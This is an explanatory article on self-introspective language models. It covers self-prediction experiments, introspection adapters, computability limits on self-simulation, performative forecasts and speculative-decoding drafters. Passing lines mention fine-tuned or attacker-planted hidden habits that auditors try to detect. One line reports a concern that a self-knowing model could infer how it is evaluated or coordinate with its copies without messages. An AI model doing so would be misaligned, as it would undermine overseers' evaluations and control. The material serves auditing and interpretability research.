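# Self-introspective models: training one part of an AI system to reproduce or describe the behaviour of the whole

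## What it means for one part of a model to speak for the whole

A self-introspective model is an AI system in which one part can state accurately what the whole system would do. Most of the research concerns large language models, the neural networks behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The part may be a small add-on, a few of the network's layers, or the same network answering a question about itself.

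In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) gave a language model the number sequence "1, 4, 6" and asked for the next number. The model produced 2. In a separate conversation, they described the same task to the same model and asked whether its response would be even or odd. The correct answer is "even", which anyone can check by giving the model the sequence. The number is the model's object-level behaviour, meaning what it does when it gets a prompt directly, and the statement about the number is a self-prediction.

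Binder and colleagues asked about a property of the number because a model asked for the number itself could have ignored the framing and simply continued the sequence. To give the number's parity, the network has to arrive at 2, or something equivalent, and then output "even" without first writing down the 2. They suggest that a model might do this by self-simulation, in which it computes its own likely answer internally and then works out the property from that answer.

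### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. The network replaces each token with a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer has two modules. Attention brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the numbers at each position separately. The numbers computed along the way are called activations and change with every input, while the weights are set during training and stay the same from one input to the next.

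Each layer adds its results to a running total. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the state after layer $\ell$ (leaving out a normalising step) as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the list of numbers that entered the stack and the other terms are the outputs of the two modules in each layer. Halfway up, the state holds everything the lower layers have contributed and nothing from the upper ones.

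After the last layer, an output head turns the final state into one score $z_i$ for each token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The number $\tau$ is the sampling temperature. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives a toy example in which the text "The dog chased" has three candidates for the next token. Scores of 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car" give probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099 at temperature 1. Recalculating with the same scores raises "cat" to about 0.86 at temperature 0.5 and lowers it to about 0.50 at temperature 2. At temperature 0, the model always picks the token with the highest score. Binder and colleagues ran their check at that setting so that each prompt had one answer for the self-prediction to match.

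A forward pass is one trip through the stack of layers, and it produces one token. The software adds that token to the text and runs the network again. The even-or-odd question is hard because Binder and colleagues did not let the model write out any reasoning first, so the network has to do any working out of its hypothetical answer inside the layers, before it outputs "even" or "odd".

### Fine-tuning and adapters

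Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text, then train it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose, which is called fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, so each fine-tuned version takes up as much storage as the original.

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. They freeze the original weights and train a small addition to them. Where a layer used to multiply its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, it now computes

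$$h = W_0x + BAx$$

Here $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $r$ is small. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. Since $B$ starts at zero, the adapter has no effect before training. A square matrix of width 12,288, the width of GPT-3, holds about 151 million numbers, while $A$ and $B$ together hold 98,304 when $r = 4$. Hu and colleagues adapted two kinds of attention matrix in GPT-3 this way, which cut the file saved for each new task from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. *BaLoRA* (2026) describes a fuller version, with a trained pair in every linear layer.

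Researchers can also remove an adapter by subtracting $BA$, which restores the original weights and lets them compare the model with and without it. They can put several adapters on one base model, such as one that gives the model a habit and another that makes it describe that habit.

### The part that does the reporting

A reporting component is the part of a system whose output people take as a statement about the whole. Its several forms differ in how much they share with the system they describe, and in whether they share weights, activations or both.

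In the number example, the reporting component is the entire network under a different prompt. The weights are the same, but the activations differ because the question about the answer is a new input and starts a new forward pass. The network can use what it would have computed on the bare sequence only if it computes it again inside the longer prompt. If the question is a follow-up in the same conversation, attention can also use what the network computed at earlier positions.

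An adapter adds a small number of weights to a model and leaves the original weights unchanged. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single LoRA adapter that makes many fine-tuned versions of one base model describe the habits they picked up in fine-tuning. They write a model with habit $i$ as $M \oplus \Delta_i$ and the network that produces the report as $M \oplus \Delta_i \oplus A$, where $M$ is the base model and $A$ is the adapter. The network that reports is therefore slightly different from the one people will use. This difference may be harmless, but that would need to be tested.

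A third option is to leave the network unchanged and attach an extra head that reads its activations. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) tests this with Llama 3.1-8B on multiple-choice questions that the model answers after writing out its reasoning. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the output of layer 18 of 32, at the last token of the question, to predict which option the model would eventually choose. The classifiers made their predictions before the model had written anything, and they beat chance on every dataset. A head like this can use the activations from the run it describes, which a fresh prompt cannot provide. However, it can only select from outcomes its designers specified and cannot describe the behaviour in words.

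The same experiment illustrates reporting from a subset of the layers, since the classifiers had no access to layers 19 to 32. A report from the lower layers can draw on their exact contributions to the running total, but on nothing that later layers add. If the network computes an answer only near the top of the stack, a component lower down can at best estimate it from the earlier layers' output.

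Lastly, researchers can fine-tune a copy of the model to explain the original, often by training it to describe the original's activations in words. The copy starts with the same weights as the original, but training changes them. Barez and colleagues note that explainers that start as a copy of the original usually do better than those built from another model, which suggests that the original already contains much of what is needed to interpret its own activations. They still class most such explainers as separate models, but concede that the line is blurry.

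### Four kinds of self-report

What a report is about decides how anyone can check it.

The easiest case is a model predicting its own next output. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) has models predict, for example, the seventh word of their own response to a prompt, without writing out any reasoning. Running the prompt then shows whether the prediction was right.

A general trait is a pattern across many outputs, such as a tendency to choose risky bets. Shenoy and colleagues used "When asked to fix spelling, I introduce additional errors instead" as one self-description in training. A single run cannot confirm or refute such a description, so researchers either sample behaviour over many prompts or implant the habit themselves to know the correct report in advance.

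A model's account of itself can also cover what caused a particular answer. Li (2026), in *Introspective Interpretability*, a post on the website of an MIT research group, imagines a medical model that diagnoses acid reflux. A doctor might want to know what drove the diagnosis, and the true explanation might be that the patient had suggested it. The output alone can't show this, because many causes could produce the same diagnosis. The natural check is a counterfactual test, which involves removing the suggestion from the prompt and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. MYCIN, a rule-based medical system of the 1970s, could display the rules it had executed, as Barez and colleagues recall, but a neural network has no such list to display.

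The last kind concerns a current internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) recorded Claude Opus 4.1's activations on text in capital letters and subtracted its activations on a control text. Lindsey then added the difference to the model's activations while asking whether it detected an injected thought. The correct answer is known because the experimenter created the state.

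Naphade and colleagues sort these more formally. They treat a model as a policy $\pi(a|s)$, which gives a probability to each possible next token $a$ after the text $s$. For any function $f$ of the policy, a model is $f$-introspective if it can compute $f(\pi(a|s), s)$ directly and with high accuracy. In the number example, $s$ is the sequence and $f$ is the parity of the response. Outputs and traits are both functions of the policy, so Naphade and colleagues call reports on them "policy introspection". A report on activations also depends on the weights, so they call it "mechanistic introspection". A report on causes can be either kind, since which words in the prompt changed the answer is a question about the policy, but which internal step changed it also depends on the weights.

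Lindsey draws the distinction differently, reserving "introspection" for current internal states and using "self-modeling" or "self-knowledge" for predictions of one's own behaviour. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but separating the kinds is useful in practice because skill at one may not carry over to another. Even among Naphade and colleagues' four policy tasks, models that scored high on one did not reliably score high on the rest. Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, led at predicting its own words and its own eventual choices in ethical dilemmas, but not at identifying which prompt had produced a given response.

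### A stricter definition

A model's report about itself can be accurate without being much of an achievement, so Li tries to define what more we should want. Under Li's definition, a model is introspective if it shows "privileged, causal self-consistency" between its explanations of itself and its internal mechanisms or external behaviour. Each of the three words adds a condition.

Self-consistency requires the description to be correct. If the medical model tends to agree with whatever the user suggests, its explanation should mention the user's suggestion.

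The causality condition rules out true descriptions that a model has merely learned to repeat. Lindsey gives the example of a model that describes itself as a transformer-based language model. The description is true, but it may come straight from training and would be the same whatever the network looked like inside. Under Li's condition, a change in behaviour must change the report. If the medical model is trained to defer less to users, its description of itself should change to match. Li also wants the reverse: training the model to state that it ignores users' suggestions should make it ignore them. This is a demanding requirement, because changing a report doesn't normally change what it describes. Li wants it because people could then correct a model by correcting its account of itself. Li concedes that it may not be possible to enforce the condition for every kind of intervention,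 and that training may break the mechanism behind the reports.

Privileged access is defined by comparison with an outsider. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the example of hunger, which you feel directly but other people must infer from your face, your words or a physiological measurement. In Li's version, a model M1 has privileged access if its account of itself is more causally self-consistent than the account of M1 that a second model, M2, can give with equal resources for training and use and access to M1's inputs and outputs. M1 does not qualify merely by running itself on a prompt and describing what happened, because M2 could run M1 and do the same. Whether current models meet this definition is disputed, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed.

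Li writes that introspective methods beat external ones "by definition". This is true because a method counts as introspective only if it beats external ones, so their superiority is not an empirical finding. How often models meet this definition, and for which kinds of report, is still an open question. Some uses do not require a model to meet it. For example, a correct description of a hidden habit is useful to an auditor even if another model could have supplied it.

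### Why people want such models

The most immediate reason to train a model to describe its own behaviour is auditing. Fine-tuning can leave a model with habits that its developers did not intend, or that an attacker planted, and the training data may not reveal them. Finding these habits without self-reports takes many test prompts or specialist analysis of the network's internals. Shenoy and colleagues want to train one adapter that works on any number of models fine-tuned from the same base, but using it still requires access to the weights. If a model could report its habits reliably without an adapter, anyone could audit it, because, as Barez and colleagues point out, a user could get the explanation by asking a follow-up question in an ordinary chat.

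Binder and colleagues hope more broadly for honest models that accurately report their beliefs, goals and dispositions, including how they would act in unusual situations. They also see a danger in this ability, because a model that knows itself well might work out how people are evaluating it, or coordinate with copies of itself without exchanging messages.

More speculatively, one could ask a model whether it is suffering or has unmet desires. At present people presume that the answers merely reflect the training data. Reports shown to depend on the model's internal states would be better evidence about those states.

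In this research, "introspection" means a measurable relation between a report and the system it describes, and it implies nothing about consciousness. Li states in a footnote that strong forms of consciousness are unlikely to emerge in current models even if they meet the definition. The connection is unsettled for humans too. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) notes that some philosophers and psychologists tie introspection closely to consciousness, while others consider it an elaborate illusion. Lindsey, whose experiments come closest to the subject, advises against drawing strong conclusions about AI consciousness from them. Some theories hold that a system must represent its own mental states to be conscious, though that may not be enough. If biology is essential to consciousness, as other theories hold, the results may be irrelevant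 to the question.

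## What a part can and cannot compute about the system that contains it

Naphade and colleagues define an $f$-introspective model as one that can directly and accurately compute some function $f$ of its own policy $\pi$. The definition does not restrict $f$, so $f$ could be the parity of the next number or the full text of a novel the model has yet to write. Some choices of $f$ are easy to compute from inside the model and others are impossible.

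### Near outputs, distant outcomes and hidden inputs

Naphade and colleagues divide policy introspection into three cases. The short-term case fixes a number of tokens $K$ and a property $g$ of the text:

$$f_{\text{short}}(\pi, s) = \sum_{y} \pi(y|s)\,g(s, y)$$

The sum runs over every possible continuation $y$ of $K$ tokens, and $\pi(y|s)$ is the probability that the model writes $y$ after the text $s$. The sum is therefore the average of $g$ over everything the model might write. If $g$ is 1 for a toxic continuation and 0 for any other, this average is the probability that the next $K$ tokens are toxic. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion continuations of only two tokens, so a model can't compute the average by checking every continuation. At temperature 0 there is only one continuation, so the average is the value of $g$ for that continuation.

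In the long-term case, $K$ grows without limit, or in practice to some large number. This case covers properties that emerge only over a long stretch of text, such as a gradual change of persona. To test it, Naphade and colleagues had each model reason in writing about an ethical dilemma ten times and averaged the probabilities it gave each option. The model then had to predict that average without writing any reasoning.

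The inverse case runs from output to input. Given an output $\tau$, the model must find the hidden input $z$ that was most likely to produce it:

$$f_{\text{inv}}(\pi, s) = \arg\max_{z} \pi(\tau|z, s)$$

Given one of its own responses, the model has to pick the prompt that led to it. The number of possible inputs is enormous, so the test offers only five options, a question and four paraphrases of it. An auditor could use this ability to work out whether a suspicious output came from an adversarial prompt.

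The word "directly" in the definition rules out written reasoning, because a model that could write freely could produce its answer and then read the property from it.

### A program can contain its own description

It may seem that no system could contain a complete description of itself, because the description would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. Computer programs avoid this regress. A quine is a program that takes no input and prints its own source code. In Python, one line is enough:

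```python
c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)
```

The string in quotation marks is a template for the whole line. The final instruction replaces `%r` with a quoted copy of the string and `%%` with `%`. The string doesn't have to contain itself, because the program uses it twice, as the template and as the text that replaces `%r`.

The general result is the second recursion theorem, which the logician Stephen Kleene published in 1938. As *A Swiss Pocket Knife for Computability* (2013) points out, Kleene had in essence constructed a self-reproducing program before anyone had built a computer to run it on. Let $f$ be any procedure that turns one program into another and always finishes. The theorem guarantees that some program $e$ behaves exactly like $f(e)$:

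$$\varphi_e \simeq \varphi_{f(e)}$$

where $\varphi_e$ is the function that $e$ computes. The proof uses the same trick as the quine. For any program $x$, let $s(x)$ be the program that runs $x$ on its own text, treats the output as a new program and runs that. Let $v$ be the program that takes $x$ and outputs $f(s(x))$, and set $e = s(v)$. Running $e$ then means running $v$ on its own text, which outputs $f(s(v))$. This is $f(e)$, which $e$ goes on to run. In practical terms, as *Fixed-point tile sets and their applications* (2009) explains, programmers may write a program as if its full text were already available to it.

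Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, apply the theorem to self-simulation. They choose an $f$ that simulates a program for at most $T$ steps, and get a program that simulates the beginning of its own run. The limit is necessary because a program that simulated its whole run step by step would have to simulate itself simulating itself, and would never finish.

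Self-description takes up space. Zhang and colleagues note that any new function in a program that contains its own description has to appear twice, in the part that runs and in the part that describes it. If a network's weights were too irregular to compress, a full description would need about as many bits as the weights. A language model's weights also exceed its context window, the amount of text it can read at once, by orders of magnitude. Kleene's theorem shows that self-knowledge involves no contradiction, but it doesn't show that training produces it. Zhang and colleagues find no evidence that current models have complete access to themselves.

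### No predictor is both fast and always right

Suppose someone claims to have a program $P$ that correctly predicts whether any program, on any input, will answer yes, answer no, or run forever. We can use $P$ to build another program, $g$. Given the text of a program $k$, $g$ runs $P$ to predict what $k$ does when given its own text, and then gives the opposite answer. If $P$ predicts that $k$ runs forever, $g$ answers yes. When we give $g$ its own text, it does something other than what $P$ predicts, so $P$ is wrong. This is a version of Alan Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a given program ever stops.

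Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applied the argument to decisions, including a decision-maker's predictions about itself. Since real decisions have deadlines, Lloyd also considered programs limited to $T$ steps, where failing to answer in time counts as a no. A predictor can then always be correct by running the program for $T$ steps and reporting the result, but it can't always be much faster than that. If $P$ were always quick enough for $g$ to run it and reverse its answer before the deadline, $g$ would again make the prediction wrong. This argument comes from Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, whose time hierarchy theorem shows more generally that programs with sufficiently more time can solve problems that no faster program can.

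These proofs show that some predictions must fail or take a long time. Lloyd goes further and writes that anyone who predicts our decisions needs, on average, at least as much computation as we do. That doesn't follow, and Lloyd gives a good counterexample. At a restaurant in Santa Fe, Lloyd would study the menu at length and always order the half plate of chile rellenos, and Lloyd's wife knew beforehand what the order would be.

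Krumm and Müller (2021) conjecture in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* that, for most programs, a general-purpose computer can reproduce the output only through some form of step-by-step simulation. Their example of an exception is a gas planet, whose orbit astronomers can calculate without following any of its molecules. They could not prove the conjecture or settle on the right formal statement of it.

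For language models, both proofs describe worst cases. The halting problem doesn't arise within a forward pass, which always goes through the same number of layers, and developers can cap the length of the output. A reporting component also has an easier task than $P$, because it only needs to be accurate about one model on the kinds of prompts people care about, and it can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong.

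### Counting the possible parts

A reporting component with $m$ bits of parameters has $2^m$ possible settings, so on its own it can compute at most $2^m$ different functions. If the systems it might have to describe can behave in more than $2^m$ ways, it cannot match some of them exactly, whatever its settings.

A system that answers yes or no to ten possible prompts can behave in $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways. A separate component with 6 bits of parameters can compute at most 64 functions, so it can exactly match at most one in sixteen of these behaviours. If one mistake is allowed, each function matches 11 behaviours, including its own, so 64 functions cover at most 704 of the 1,024. If two mistakes are allowed, counting no longer rules out covering all 1,024. A component with a single bit, which always answers yes or always answers no, can get at least half of the answers right for any system.

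The bound therefore restricts exact copies severely and rough ones much less. It also applies to arbitrary systems, whereas training makes networks fairly regular. A small component may reproduce one simple behaviour exactly even though it could never reproduce everything else the model does.

The counting argument applies only when the component works from the prompt alone. If it can read the whole network's activations, its output depends on the network's weights as well as its own, and $2^m$ no longer limits how many systems it can match. A component with no parameters could match every possible system by reading the network's final answer and repeating it, but this would be useless as a forecast because the network has to finish first. A head that reads the activations halfway up the network has to make up for the upper layers with its own parameters, so the counting limit applies again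 to that part of the computation.

Sharing weights loosens the bound in a similar way. When a model answers a question about itself, the same weights produce both the behaviour and the report. This is also how Shenoy and colleagues' single adapter can give different descriptions of different fine-tuned models, since it runs inside a different network each time.

### Forecasts that change the behaviour

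So far the self-report has not affected the behaviour it describes. Binder and colleagues made sure of this by asking about the next number in a separate conversation. If a model states what it will do and then acts in the same conversation, its statement becomes part of the input and can affect what it does. If a system acts when the forecast is "no" and does nothing when the forecast is "yes", neither forecast can be correct, however much the forecaster knows.

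Economists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. According to Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate public economic forecasts were generally impossible because people would react to them. Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon, writing about election polls the same year, showed that a correct forecast can exist even when people react to it. Their argument assumes that outcomes vary continuously with the forecast and stay within bounds.

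Let $r$ be the announced probability that a system will act, and $b(r)$ the actual probability once the system has received the announcement. A forecast is correct if $b(r) = r$, which makes $r$ a fixed point of $b$. Since $b(r)$ is a probability, $b(r) - r$ is zero or positive at $r = 0$ and zero or negative at $r = 1$. If $b$ is continuous, the difference must be zero for some $r$ between 0 and 1 inclusive, so a correct forecast exists. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends this result to forecasts of several quantities at once.

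For example, suppose each increase in the announced probability makes the system less likely to act:

$$b(r) = 0.9 - 0.6r$$

Setting $b(r) = r$ gives $1.6r = 0.9$, so $r = 0.5625$. If the forecaster announces 0.5625, the system acts with exactly that probability. One way to find this number is to repeatedly replace the forecast with the probability it produces. Announcing 0.9 produces an actual probability of 0.36, announcing 0.36 produces 0.684, and announcing 0.684 produces 0.4896. Each error is 0.6 times the size of the one before, so the forecasts converge to 0.5625.

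Repeatedly correcting a forecast doesn't always work. With $b(r) = 1 - r$, announcing 0.9 produces 0.1 and announcing 0.1 produces 0.9, so the forecaster alternates between them forever. Yet 0.5 is a correct forecast, and a forecaster who knows $b$ can find it by solving $b(r) = r$ and announce it the first time. The philosopher Roger Buck had taken the 1954 theorem to depend on a converging series of revisions, and Grunberg and Modigliani corrected this in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965).

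Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that knowing $b$ includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, so a correct forecast may exist without anyone being able to find it. In richer settings, one may not exist at all. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even otherwise well-behaved economies may have no statistically correct forecast unless the forecast draws on a very narrow class of data.

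There may also be no correct forecast if a system's behaviour changes discontinuously with the forecast. Suppose a system acts with probability 0.9 when the announced probability is below 0.5, and with probability 0.1 otherwise. No single number is correct. If a forecaster announces 0.49 or 0.51 with equal probability, the forecast and the system's probability of acting both average 0.5. Perdomo proves that forecasters can efficiently find randomised forecasts that match outcomes on average, however abruptly the outcomes respond to the forecasts. But such forecasts may be useless. In this example, each announcement is wrong by about 40 percentage points.

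More than one forecast can also be correct. If $b(r) = r$, every announcement is correct, but announcing 0 or 1 determines the outcome, while announcing 0.5 gives no information about it. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) describe a newspaper that uses an AI to predict bank runs, and whose readers withdraw their money if they expect one. In their model, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true. The newspaper can't use accuracy to choose among them, even though a run is much less likely after a forecast of 10% than after one of 90%.

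The way people reward a forecaster can make matters worse. A common penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the system acts and 0 if it doesn't. When forecasts have no influence, announcing the true probability minimises the expected penalty. In the example with $b(r) = 0.9 - 0.6r$, the expected penalty is

$$b(r)(1-r)^2 + (1-b(r))r^2 = 0.9 - 2.4r + 2.2r^2$$

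This is smallest at $r \approx 0.545$, when the system actually acts with probability 0.573, so the best-scoring forecast is slightly wrong. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this almost always happens under mild conditions. With two possible outcomes, a specially designed penalty can make the error as small as one likes, but with three or more, no penalty can do this for every system. They also simulated 948 random systems with five outcomes, and the best-scoring forecast was on average 0.10 away from the true probabilities.

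Their remedy is to hold the behaviour fixed while adjusting the forecast, then let the behaviour respond and repeat. Under suitable conditions, this leads to a fixed point. Training a model on a record of its past behaviour also holds the behaviour fixed, since the model's output cannot change the record. Forecasters can also describe what would happen under each of several actions, as in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025). In the example, the forecaster would report the whole rule $0.9 - 0.6r$, which stays true whatever number the forecaster announces.

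The problem arises for language models whenever the report comes before the behaviour in the same text. At temperature 0 the continuous solution isn't available, because the model either acts or doesn't. At higher temperatures it may be available, but only approximately, because a written report has to round its number. In the example, announcing 0.56 leads to a true probability of 0.564, which is close enough for most purposes.

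### Running out of layers

In self-simulation, a model has to compute first its answer and then a property of that answer, all in one forward pass. The layers run in a fixed order, so in the number example the 2 has to be available, in some form, before the layers that compute its parity. A model that normally computes its answer only in the last layer has no layers left for the second step, unless training moves the answer earlier.

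Self-prediction is much harder for longer outputs. When a model writes normally, it runs a new pass for every token, and each pass can build on the tokens before it. In a network with 32 layers, like Llama 3.1-8B, the hundredth token can depend on a chain of up to 3,200 layer computations, while a self-prediction that has to be a single token can depend on a chain of only 32. A longer prompt doesn't help much, because the network processes the prompt's tokens in parallel, which doesn't lengthen the chain. The model should therefore be unable to simulate a long response token by token, and Binder and colleagues found that their models failed on longer outputs.

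Zhang and colleagues cite a formal version of this limit, William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal's proof that a single forward pass of a standard transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. Circuits of a fixed depth can solve these problems however long the input is. Computer scientists widely believe that many step-by-step computations fall outside this class, but nobody has proved this for any efficiently solvable problem. The theorem also concerns inputs of growing length, so we can't use it to predict whether a particular model will get the seventh word of a particular answer right. The number of layers is a better guide to that.

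Written reasoning partly avoids the limit because each token adds another pass through the model, but it also removes the restriction that makes the task introspective. Some newer designs loop through the same layers several times or reason in their activations without producing text. These designs could allow longer self-simulations, although Zhang and colleagues caution that looping designs train less efficiently and may not be guaranteed to stop.

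Depth is the one limit here that ordinary transformers face every time they predict themselves without writing anything down. But it limits simulation, and a model may be able to predict a distant outcome without simulating the steps in between. If someone asks in French for a thousand-word story, the model can predict that the last word will be French without knowing what the word is. The choice at the end of a long piece of reasoning may be just as predictable if the model strongly favours one option from the start. A single pass is much less likely to predict the choice correctly if it depends on something the model works out along the way.

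## Layers and heads trained to forecast the rest of the network

Several recent language models, including Qwen3.8 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, come with a small component that predicts what the full model will write next (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, *When Does Better Acceptance Pay?*, 2026). Developers add it to make the model generate text faster. A forward pass often spends more time fetching weights from memory than doing arithmetic. If this component guesses the next few tokens, the full model can check them all in one pass, the same way it processes the tokens of a prompt, instead of running a separate pass for each.

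### Drafts that the full model checks

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, showed how to do this without changing what the model writes. A drafter, which can be any cheaper model, proposes $\gamma$ tokens. The full model then computes its own probabilities at each of those positions. Let $p(x)$ be the full model's probability for token $x$ and $q(x)$ the drafter's. The software keeps a drafted token with probability 1 if $p(x)$ is at least as large as $q(x)$, and with probability $p(x)/q(x)$ otherwise. The probability that the drafter proposes $x$ and the software keeps it is therefore

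$$q(x)\min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right) = \min(p(x), q(x))$$

Adding this up over the vocabulary gives the acceptance rate at that position:

$$\beta = \sum_x \min(p(x), q(x))$$

In the earlier example, the full model gave "cat", "ball" and "car" probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099 as continuations of "The dog chased". Suppose a drafter gives them 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05. The acceptance rate is 0.659 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.859. It would be 1 if the two sets of probabilities were identical and 0 if they had no token in common, so it is a natural measure of how well the part matches the whole.

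When the software rejects a token, it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement using the probability that the drafter failed to cover, $p(x) - \min(p(x), q(x))$, rescaled to sum to 1. In the example, the drafter gave "ball" 0.092 too little and "car" 0.049 too little, which together make up the 0.141 chance of a rejection. The system ends up writing "ball" with probability 0.15 + 0.092 = 0.242, exactly as the full model would have done alone. The same sum works for every token:

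$$\min(p(x), q(x)) + \left[p(x) - \min(p(x), q(x))\right] = p(x)$$

To find how many tokens a round produces, assume that each drafted token survives with the same probability $\alpha$, independently of the others. Every round yields at least one token, since a rejection comes with a replacement. It yields at least two with probability $\alpha$, at least three with probability $\alpha^2$, and so on up to $\gamma + 1$, because the checking pass supplies an extra token if the whole draft survives. The expected number is

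$$1 + \alpha + \alpha^2 + \dots + \alpha^\gamma = \frac{1-\alpha^{\gamma+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\gamma = 4$, this is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.4096, or about 3.36 tokens for each pass of the full model. If each drafting step takes 5% as long as a full pass, the four steps add 20% to the time of each round, so the system runs about 2.8 times as fast as the full model alone.

The proof holds for any drafter, even one that picks tokens at random. A poor drafter wastes time, but it can't change the probability of any text the system might write, so nobody has to trust it. Few other self-reports have such a guarantee. For example, an auditor can't confirm a description of a hidden habit with a single pass that takes little compute.

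Leviathan and colleagues tested drafters on an 11-billion-parameter translation model at temperature 0. The full model accepted 75% of the guesses from a 77-million-parameter drafter, which made the system 3.4 times as fast. It accepted 82% from an 800-million-parameter drafter, but that drafter was so much slower to run that the speed-up fell to 1.7 times. It also accepted about 20% from a bigram model, a table of how often one token follows another, which contains nothing specific to the model it is predicting. Some of any drafter's success therefore comes from the predictability of language, so a high acceptance rate is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

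### Drafters that use the model's own layers

*LayerSkip* (2024) drafts tokens with the first $E$ of a model's $L$ layers instead of a separate small model. The software stops at layer $E$, applies the output head to the running total and reads off a token. After drafting a few tokens this way, it runs the other $L - E$ layers to check them, reusing what the lower layers have already computed. Training prepares the model for exits at every depth, so developers can choose a smaller $E$ for faster drafts or a larger one for better drafts.

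The training matters because lower layers are not normally trained to produce states that the output head can use. *Cannot Wait to Verify* (2026) explains that skipping layers in an ordinary model distorts the drafts and lowers the acceptance rate. *SpecBound* (2026) also drafts by exiting early, and runs every token through all the layers before the user sees it.

The EAGLE family of drafters adds a small component that reads the full model's activations. In *EAGLE-3*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2025) record activations from a low, a middle and a high layer during the full model's last pass. They compress the three lists of numbers into one, combine it with the token the model has just produced, and pass the result through a single trained layer and an output head. Earlier versions read only the top layer, whose state is specialised for predicting the next token. The full model has already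 chosen that token by the time drafting starts, so the drafter has to predict the one after it.

Earlier versions of the drafter also had to predict the full model's next top-layer activations and derive the token from them. Li and colleagues dropped this requirement, which had hindered token prediction, and trained the drafter on tokens alone. On a conversation benchmark with Llama 3.1 8B, this raised the speed-up from 3.16 to 3.82 times, and reading all three layers raised it to 4.40.

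After its first guess, the drafter must use its own output in place of new activations from the full model, which hasn't processed that guess yet. Li and colleagues trained the drafter on these later steps too. Its acceptance rate then stayed almost level as it relied more on its own output, whereas the original EAGLE's fell sharply.

### How good the match is

Published speeds are a poor guide to how well a drafter matches its model. Li and colleagues report that EAGLE-3 gives speed-ups of 3.0 to 6.5 for a single user. But when *Teaching Diffusion to Speculate Left-to-Right* (2026), which proposes a rival method, retrained EAGLE-3 for Llama 3 8B and ran it in different software, the speed-up was only 1.4 to 1.5. Zhou and colleagues compared four drafters on school mathematics problems. The gap between the fastest and slowest was 4.60 in the published speed-ups, 2.84 when they ran the released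 versions under the same conditions, and 1.53 when they retrained all four on the same data. Gains in commercial use can still be large. *Exstill* (2026) cites a report that DeepSeek-V4 runs 60–85% faster for each user with a newer drafter, DSpark, than with the simpler one it replaced.

The match also depends heavily on the text. Zhou and colleagues tested DFlash, a drafter that proposes a whole block of tokens at once, and measured 6.60 tokens per round on the five benchmarks where the full model's next token was most predictable, and 4.14 on the other five. Even within one text, the full model's predictions tended to be more certain for the tokens it accepted than for the ones it rejected.

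An auditor can learn only a limited amount from a drafter's average agreement with the full model. A drafter that agrees on 95% of tokens may be matching mostly routine words and failing on the few that decide what a sentence means, such as "not". In speculative decoding, the full model checks the drafted tokens and catches those errors. Without that check, a small component could look like an excellent copy of the model and still miss the behaviour people are worried about.

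A drafter's own probabilities give some warning of which tokens the full model will reject. In *Give the Drafter a Second Chance to Guess*, Le, Dong and colleagues (2026) studied a drafter from the EAGLE line attached to Llama 3.1 8B. The full model accepted 95.6% of tokens when the drafter gave its top token a probability of at least 0.9, about 52% when that probability was between 0.5 and 0.6, and about 7% in the lowest range. These acceptance rates are close to the drafter's probabilities.

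However, the drafter may give a low probability either because the full model's probabilities are also spread across several tokens, or because the drafter's single layer couldn't work out the one token that the full model rates as highly likely. Le and colleagues found that the drafter's probabilities look the same in both cases. In 17% of all rejections, the drafter's confidence was low while the full model gave one token a probability of at least 0.9. They trained a small gate to choose positions where more computation might help and gave the drafter extra passes there, which raised the number of accepted tokens per round by 5–10% on average.

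Some developers relax the check so that more drafts pass, which removes the guarantee. *Acceptance Is Not Speed* (2026) found that this can make answers longer, up to 3.28 times as long in one pairing of drafter and model, so a system that accepts more tokens per round may still take longer to finish. Accuracy can also fall. At the most relaxed settings, it dropped by at least two percentage points in 22 of 25 comparisons with one EAGLE-3 drafter.

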